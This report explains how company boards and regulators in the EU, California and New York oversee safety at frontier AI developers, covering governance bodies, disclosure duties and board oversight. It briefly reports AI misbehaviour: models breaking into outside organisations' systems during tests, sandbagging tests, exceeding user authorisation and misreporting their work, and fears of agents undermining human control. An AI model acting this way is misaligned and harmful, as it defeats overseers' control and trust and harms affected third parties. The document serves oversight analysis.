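# How boards and regulators judge safety performance at frontier AI developers from a distance

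## Who the overseers are and what they have to judge

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Company directors and public officials oversee their safety by judging whether they keep the risk from those models low. The risks are mostly severe: that a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, helps someone break into important computer systems, or acts outside the control of the people running it. These overseers do not run the tests, write the safeguards or watch the training runs. Their distance from that work consists of the other people, layers of reporting and limits on access that separate them from it.

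Most of this oversight is new. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers voluntarily committed to publish their policies for managing severe risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned survey of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Legal duties followed, and the European Union's powers to enforce its rules took effect in August 2026. New laws in New York and Illinois apply from the start of 2027.

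### The overseers

The nearest overseer is the developer's own board. Directors can question managers, commission reviews and replace the chief executive, and some boards give the detailed work to a safety committee. In other high-risk industries a board would usually also lean on a senior risk officer and an internal audit team. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for both in the published safety policies of twelve developers. Only Anthropic described a risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. (A company may, of course, have auditors whom it leaves out of a public policy.)

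The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the Office's powers article by article: it can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office began with formal requests for information, the first of which it sent on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

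Three American states have their own laws. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody has yet settled what counts as a violation. New York is creating an office called DIGIT within its Department of Financial Services. DIGIT will register large developers and receive their incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and will publish an annual report, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* also describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review what companies submit. The centre should give DIGIT access to some technical staff who do not work for a developer. Illinois will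 require independent audits.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models but are not regulators. The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers work with it voluntarily. Under a presidential order of 2 June 2026, they may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but the order expressly does not authorise licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill introduced in November would make such reviews compulsory. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary scheme in August without disclosing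 the document, the metrics or the starting date.

CAISSI is also currently weak. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. The same article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares it with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets the standards that manufacturers must meet. No American body does all of that for AI models. The lack of publishing is the practical loss for directors and state officials, because government tests are of little use to them if they can't read the results.

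Access and authority therefore tend to belong to different overseers. A board has plenty of both, but its members are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The AI Office has authority but little direct access to developers' work. The testing institutes can examine the models directly, but they have no power to compel developers to do anything.

### Effort, documents, results and risk

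Overseers hear about effort, documents, results and levels of risk under the name of safety, and it is easy to mistake one for another. Suppose the worry is that a model will help a novice make a chemical weapon. The developer may have hired thirty chemists to work on the problem (effort), published a policy on what it will do once a model can give such help (a document), and reported the model's score on a chemistry test (a result). The level of risk is how likely someone is to use the model to hurt people who would otherwise have gone unharmed, and how many people they would hurt.

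Safety performance is how well a developer keeps that risk low over time. The other three matter only so far as they bear on it. Thirty chemists lower the risk if they work on the right problem and managers act on what they find. An overseer who rewards headcount will get a larger staff, which may not lower the risk.

Documents can mislead in a similar way. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure whether a company has written a commitment down, so they don't show that Anthropic's models are four times as safe as Cohere's. Stelling and colleagues warn that they did not assess how good the commitments were, and that companies may not follow them.

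Test results are a closer measure of the risk, but still an incomplete one. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with CAISSI, about chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 frontier models it tested got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it still answered in most cases. An overseer should want to know this, but the danger also depends on three things the score doesn't measure: whether the answers help a novice more than a textbook would, whether the novice can obtain the chemicals, and whether the developer's filters and account monitoring would catch the attempt.

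A model can also score well on benchmarks and still behave badly. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

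Nobody can measure the level of risk directly, because it concerns events that have not happened. Engineers in older industries estimate failure rates instead and hold systems to a numerical limit. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Some models distinguish a test from real use, and some have underperformed on tests in experiments, so even a careful search that finds no problem leaves real doubt. Developers also have not fixed the level of risk they are aiming for. All twelve in the Stelling study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept.

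### Why the overseer starts at a disadvantage

The developer knows more than the overseer does. It knows what data it trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and it often has unreleased models that are more capable than anything on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had steered the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission therefore depended on the companies even for the number of incidents. Uuk also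 summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the most demanding duties in the Act rest on what developers declare about themselves.

Some of this secrecy is justified, for example to protect trade secrets and keep models secure. The developer's advantage is also limited, because its own staff rely on the same unreliable tests. Even an overseer who obtained every file in the company would not find the level of risk recorded there.

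The developer also has reasons to look safe. It can lose customers by delaying a release for more testing, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. A reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and deal with regulators. Stelling and colleagues argue for public scoring partly because companies that care about their reputation may improve. That seems right, but a company can also benefit from improving only what outsiders can see. It can appear safer than it is without anyone lying, because someone in the company chooses which tests to run, when to stop looking for problems and what goes into the summary.

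In many fields, the accident record eventually shows how safe an organization is. Aviation and nuclear power improved largely by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on this, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible. The accident record also reveals little for a long time. A developer with a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe each year and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance will most likely both go a decade without a catastrophe.

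### The documents an overseer meets

Most of what an overseer reads about a developer's safety, the developer wrote. Four kinds of document recur.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. It usually centers on conditional promises. For example, the company might promise to tighten security, restrict use and monitor more closely if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has.

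System cards leave a gap because a developer may use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Risk reports cover this internal deployment. In them, the developer periodically assesses the risks from all its models, including those that only its own staff can use. New York's quarterly summaries will specifically cover catastrophic risk from internal use.

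A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that their controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A system card can list test results without explaining what follows from them, but in a safety case the developer has to state the inference, so a sceptical reader can challenge it.

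### Evaluation, audit and inspection

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. An audit is an independent check, against fixed criteria, of whether a company has the controls it claims to have and whether they work. In an inspection, a public official uses legal powers to examine a company or its models, with or without the company's consent, and decides what to look at.

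Suppose a company has a filter meant to block requests for nerve agent recipes. An evaluator sends it a thousand disguised requests and counts how many get through. An auditor checks whether the filter was running on every product on the dates the company gave, and whether staff reviewed its alerts as company policy requires. An inspector can demand the logs and, if something in them looks odd, investigate it in another department. The filter might pass the audit but fail the evaluation, because a company can run a poor filter exactly as its policy describes.

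Writers use terms such as "audit", "evaluation" and "inspection" loosely, so an overseer should check what each writer means. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, count formal reviews of a model's performance as audits. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to "evaluate" a model, although an examination that the developer cannot refuse is closer to an inspection.

### The order of the job

Suppose a board receives a slide stating that a new model has passed its chemical weapons tests. The directors need more information than the slide holds, so they ask for the evaluators' full report. They then check for distortion by comparing the two to see which doubts were dropped as the findings went up through the company. The next step is attribution, or establishing which people, teams or AI systems produced the result. The team that built the safeguard may also have graded it, or the good score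 may be due entirely to a contractor who has since left. The directors can then have the result tested by someone who did not produce it and who has enough access to find a fault. Finally, they judge whether the risk is low enough to release the model, usually having to decide with some of their questions still open.

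## What reaches a board, and what a board can demand

A director who wants to read the evaluators' full report on a chemical weapons test has to know it exists. Directors usually learn that from managers, who also choose most of what else the board hears about a model's safety. Directors have to judge when to accept the managers' selection and when to look for information beyond it.

### Who selects the information

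Most safety information reaches directors in briefings. A senior manager picks the topics, prepares the slides and answers the questions. Committee papers are more detailed, but managers generally write those too, and they agree the agenda with the committee's chair. Before a release, directors may also receive a recommendation to go ahead. The people who write it have often worked on the release for months, and they include whichever doubts they think deserve a director's time.

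Internal auditors depend less on managers. In most large companies they report to a board committee, which approves their work plan and can send them to examine something the chief executive has not mentioned. But Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' published policies give internal auditors no part in safety.

Staff can tell a director what happened before anyone has summarised it. But they also choose what to report, and an employee may have a grievance or know only one part of the work. Staff may also fear for their jobs. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on confidential information. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports that the researchers then wrote to several of the company's safety oversight groups. The researchers said they had lost their jobs for putting safety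 first, which OpenAI denied. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate before approaching a director.

Directors can demand far more information than managers offer them. Under section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. A board can also hire its own lawyers and technical experts. But section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and carefully chosen experts tell them, so directors have the legal power to check what a briefing says but little legal reason to do so until something looks wrong.

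### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

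Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. She said Altman had not told directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes were working.

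*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's (2025) biography of Altman, describes two more specific episodes from around the end of 2022. Altman told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. At about the same time, another director learned that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, but only because she happened to meet an employee who was willing to tell her.

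Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. He had also apologised for handling a conflict with a former director with too little grace and care. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, defended him in *The Economist*. They pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to the charge of concealment, because managers may honestly have thought the launch too minor to mention. But they did not expect ChatGPT to become one of the most widely used products in the world, which is a good reason for directors to decide in advance which events managers must report.

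The new board's outside law firm, WilmerHale, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

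The summary does not establish whether Toner's specific complaints were accurate. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because they cannot rely on what he tells them about safety, even if no particular product worries them.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Delaying a release is a less drastic way for a board to deal with bad information than dismissing a chief executive, and OpenAI now has a committee that can delay releases. In 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become independent of management, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee.

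Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until its concerns are addressed.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan for about a year and attached conditions. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings required the Safety and Security Committee to stay with the nonprofit. The committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

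California Attorney General Rob Bonta addressed Kolter's access to information in a memorandum described by Fortune (2025). Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company board's meetings as an observer, and he receives the information it gets about safety decisions. This access matters because an observer lacks a director's statutory right to inspect the company's records. But anything managers leave out of the board's papers will also be missing from Kolter's copy.

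Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune carried, that the committee can "request delays" of releases. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that he confirmed a power to delay or block them. The difference matters because managers can refuse a request. Delaware's condition is the better guide to the committee's legal power. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, so its use of that power is unknown. If it has never held one up, managers may be fixing problems before the committee sees them, or the committee may be approving whatever it receives.

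In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Like Kolter, he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. In its announcement, the Foundation identified Kolter as the committee's chair but did not list the other current members.

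In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains his decision. He thinks AI systems may be able to do AI research themselves in anywhere from several months to several years, and that progress could then accelerate very quickly. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, and he fears this could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and describes these figures as subjective beliefs.

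Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He wants outsiders to judge all developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee meets in private, so it deserves little credit yet by that standard.

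Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing institute since renamed CAISSI. He will recuse himself there from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but the already weak institute will lose his help in evaluating any company's models. The Foundation announced no similar recusal at OpenAI, where he might have to weigh test results from his government colleagues.

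The committee's role in OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model is unclear. In late September 2026, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it told them about the work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* includes Jain's explanation but does not mention the committee.

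Two months later, OpenAI described its process in general terms in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Staff review safety at each stage, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review their decisions, and the board committee oversees the process. That oversight could mean ordering the halt, agreeing to it or hearing about it afterwards. Jain's statement suggests that managers made the decision, which is mildly encouraging about the managers, but the case does not prove that the committee works.

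### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic's special safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the Trust authority to elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of share. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, although a board majority could.

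The Trust's majority depends on a director it can't choose alone. The Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Other shareholders elect three more, and Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes for those seats. The Trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent. Observers expect the founders to control that committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on it under an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rules, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported.

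A vacancy can also remove the Trust's majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that directors elected by the Trust held three of the six filled seats in early October, before the share sale. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. A reader who knew only that the Trust elects a majority would have misjudged who would win a vote that month.

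The founders could also dissolve the Trust, but only if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders approved, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said in the article that founders and employees, many of whom now own valuable shares, could join forces to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over, for example, delaying a powerful model for extra tests. A single founder who sided with the trustees could still block the Trust's dissolution.

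*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its membership partly supports this. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. Trustees with such backgrounds can choose independent directors but would need help to judge whether a safety test was any good. The Trust does receive regular safety briefings and can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports.

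The board also has a safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Novartis has to prove to regulators that its products are safe, which gives Narasimhan useful experience. But unlike Kolter and Christiano, neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they will depend more on others to explain a result.

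Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether the company had met its safety requirements, then sent their decision and the supporting reports to the board and the Trust before going ahead. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been a listed company only since 19 November, so nobody has seen it face that choice.

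### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Much less is public about the other boards. The February 2025 version of Google's safety framework made internal councils, not the directors of its parent company, Alphabet, responsible for approving its response to a dangerous capability. Alphabet's directors have traditionally overseen risk through their audit committee. In 2024, shareholders voted down a proposal from Trillium Asset Management to add AI to that committee's charter. Alphabet settled a shareholder lawsuit over competition law the following year by agreeing to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance.

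Meta's board has had an audit and risk committee and a privacy committee. In its February 2025 framework, Meta left decisions about dangerous models to senior managers. SpaceX owns xAI, and there appears to be no public account of how SpaceX's directors oversee xAI's models.

None of the three companies appears to have published which safety papers its directors read before a release, or whether the directors have ever delayed a release. But Google, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that calls for a board committee, so more may become public.

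Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median developer scored 20% on risk governance, while a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%. Most developers could therefore explain much more about who decides by copying what others already publish.

### The Delaware duty of oversight

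Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, so their directors have a legal duty of oversight. Judges developed this duty in lawsuits that shareholders brought against directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

The first case was *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists and brings them the information they need. He added that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors can fail in two ways, by setting up no reporting system at all or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it.

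Shareholders rarely got such a claim past its first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings for years. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The company replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It said that food safety was "mission critical" to an ice cream company and that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

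A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that directors did not discuss it regularly, and that managers reported on it only when they chose to. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and did not press managers on whether the aircraft was safe. The judge let the claim proceed. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

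A frontier developer's board would struggle to deny that severe risks from its models are mission critical. The board should have a committee or a regular agenda item for these risks, a rule about what managers must report and when, and minutes showing that directors discussed the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic already have committees, so a lawsuit against their directors would probably be hard to win.

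This standard is easy to meet because directors are liable for bad faith, not poor judgement. Directors who meet every quarter and honestly believe a misleading briefing have probably done their legal duty. Judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2022 a judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The board had gone about two years without a report on cybersecurity, but the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. Claims about AI safety may become easier as states pass laws that shareholders can accuse a developer of breaking. Even then, a successful claim would compensate the company rather than the people hurt by its products.

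### What to request before a release

A committee that wants to do more than avoid a lawsuit should decide what to request well before anyone proposes a release date. The example below is for a model that may have dangerous abilities.

| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| The full report of every safety test, sent to the committee when managers receive it | Directors can compare the report with the managers' summary and see which doubts are missing. |
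| A list of the tests that staff planned, ran, repeated or dropped | Repeating an unreliable test makes a pass likely. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing once, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. |
| The pass mark for each test, the date staff set it and any later change | Someone who sets the mark after seeing the score can make sure that the model passes. |
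| The exact version that staff tested, and every change since | Further training can change how a model behaves, so an old result may no longer hold. |
| The names of those who built each safeguard and those who tested it | The same team may have done both. |
| All incidents and near misses from internal use, including unexplained ones | A model can behave well in tests and badly in real work. |
| A case against release by someone outside the product team, with any dissenting views unedited | The people recommending release have little reason to look hard for objections. |
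| The cost of a one-month delay, including any bonuses that depend on the date | Directors can see how much pressure the authors of the recommendation are under. |
| An hour with testers whom the committee chooses, without managers present | Testers may mention problems that managers left out, as the OpenAI employee did about India. |
| A plan for withdrawing the model, and how long that would take | A mistaken release does less damage if staff can reverse it quickly. |

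The committee should ask for everything at least a week before it meets, and agree with managers that it will not approve a release until the papers arrive. Managers may object that this will slow them down, but most of the items should already exist if staff have tested the model properly, and the committee can waive some for a minor update. The minutes should record what the committee requested, what it received and, if anything was missing, why it went ahead anyway.

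## What developers must disclose by law

A board committee can delay a release until the documents arrive, but most public authorities have to work with what the law requires developers to send them. The most important laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Each requires developers to document how they manage severe risks, report on new models and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. The laws differ in how much the authority sees, how soon, and whether anyone can check the information.

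### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

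Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An open licence doesn't lift these duties (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). They began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. An overseer therefore needs to know when a model came onto the market as well as who made it.

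The Act doesn't specify what a good risk assessment contains. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of that detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

One of the two main documents signatories send the AI Office is the safety framework, which they must hand over unredacted within five business days of adopting it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the framework must sort risk into tiers by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond any current model, and the developer must estimate when its models will reach that tier so that officials have time to prepare.

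The other document is a model report, which gives the test results, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It is due when the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version then and take up to 15 more business days to send the full report. The developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The public gets only summaries of the framework and the report, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

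The Code also requires a developer to assign responsibility for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The developer must describe in its framework who does what, and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A director could usefully ask to see that part of the framework first.

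For incidents, the Code replaces "undue delay" with a number of days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

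The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to withhold a report.

### The first information requests

The Commission can check what developers send it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office usually requests documents under Article 91 first, and can then evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents are inadequate. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

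Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the Office, dates them to 24 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that leading developers had received questions but did not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

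Press reports have confused the Commission's safety inquiries with its questions about copyright and training data. Arab48 wrote in October that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. If Mondaq is right, most of those companies were answering the questions about copyright and training data, and far fewer face a safety inquiry.

The Commission is examining safety at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organizations' systems. Commission officials said at the end of July that both companies had told them privately before the news became public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Their account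 qualifies Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a blog post, though members of the European Parliament may still have learned of it that way.

The Commission demanded far more detail from both companies than they had volunteered, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a report by Euronews. The same article explains that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Some specialists conclude that the Act did not cover these incidents. A Commission official replied that it can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.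 Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach.

OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, so OpenAI may have broken the rule or may have read it narrowly. Until the threshold is settled, officials can't assume that no incidents occurred just because they received no formal reports.

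### California

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties. Most of the demanding duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

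The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

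A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased models and manages the risk from internal use. If the company changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

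Some information goes only to the state. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. The Office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law.

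Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model or loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. On a plain reading, the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified only under the rule about deception, if at all. The agency that receives these reports may therefore not learn of events that any competent board would want to discuss.

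Nobody in the state government routinely checks whether the documents are true. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 does not let it demand internal test results or examine a model. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and only the Attorney General can sue over a violation. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

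### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies many of California's definitions and duties almost word for word, so a developer that has prepared for one state's law has done most of the preparation for the other's.

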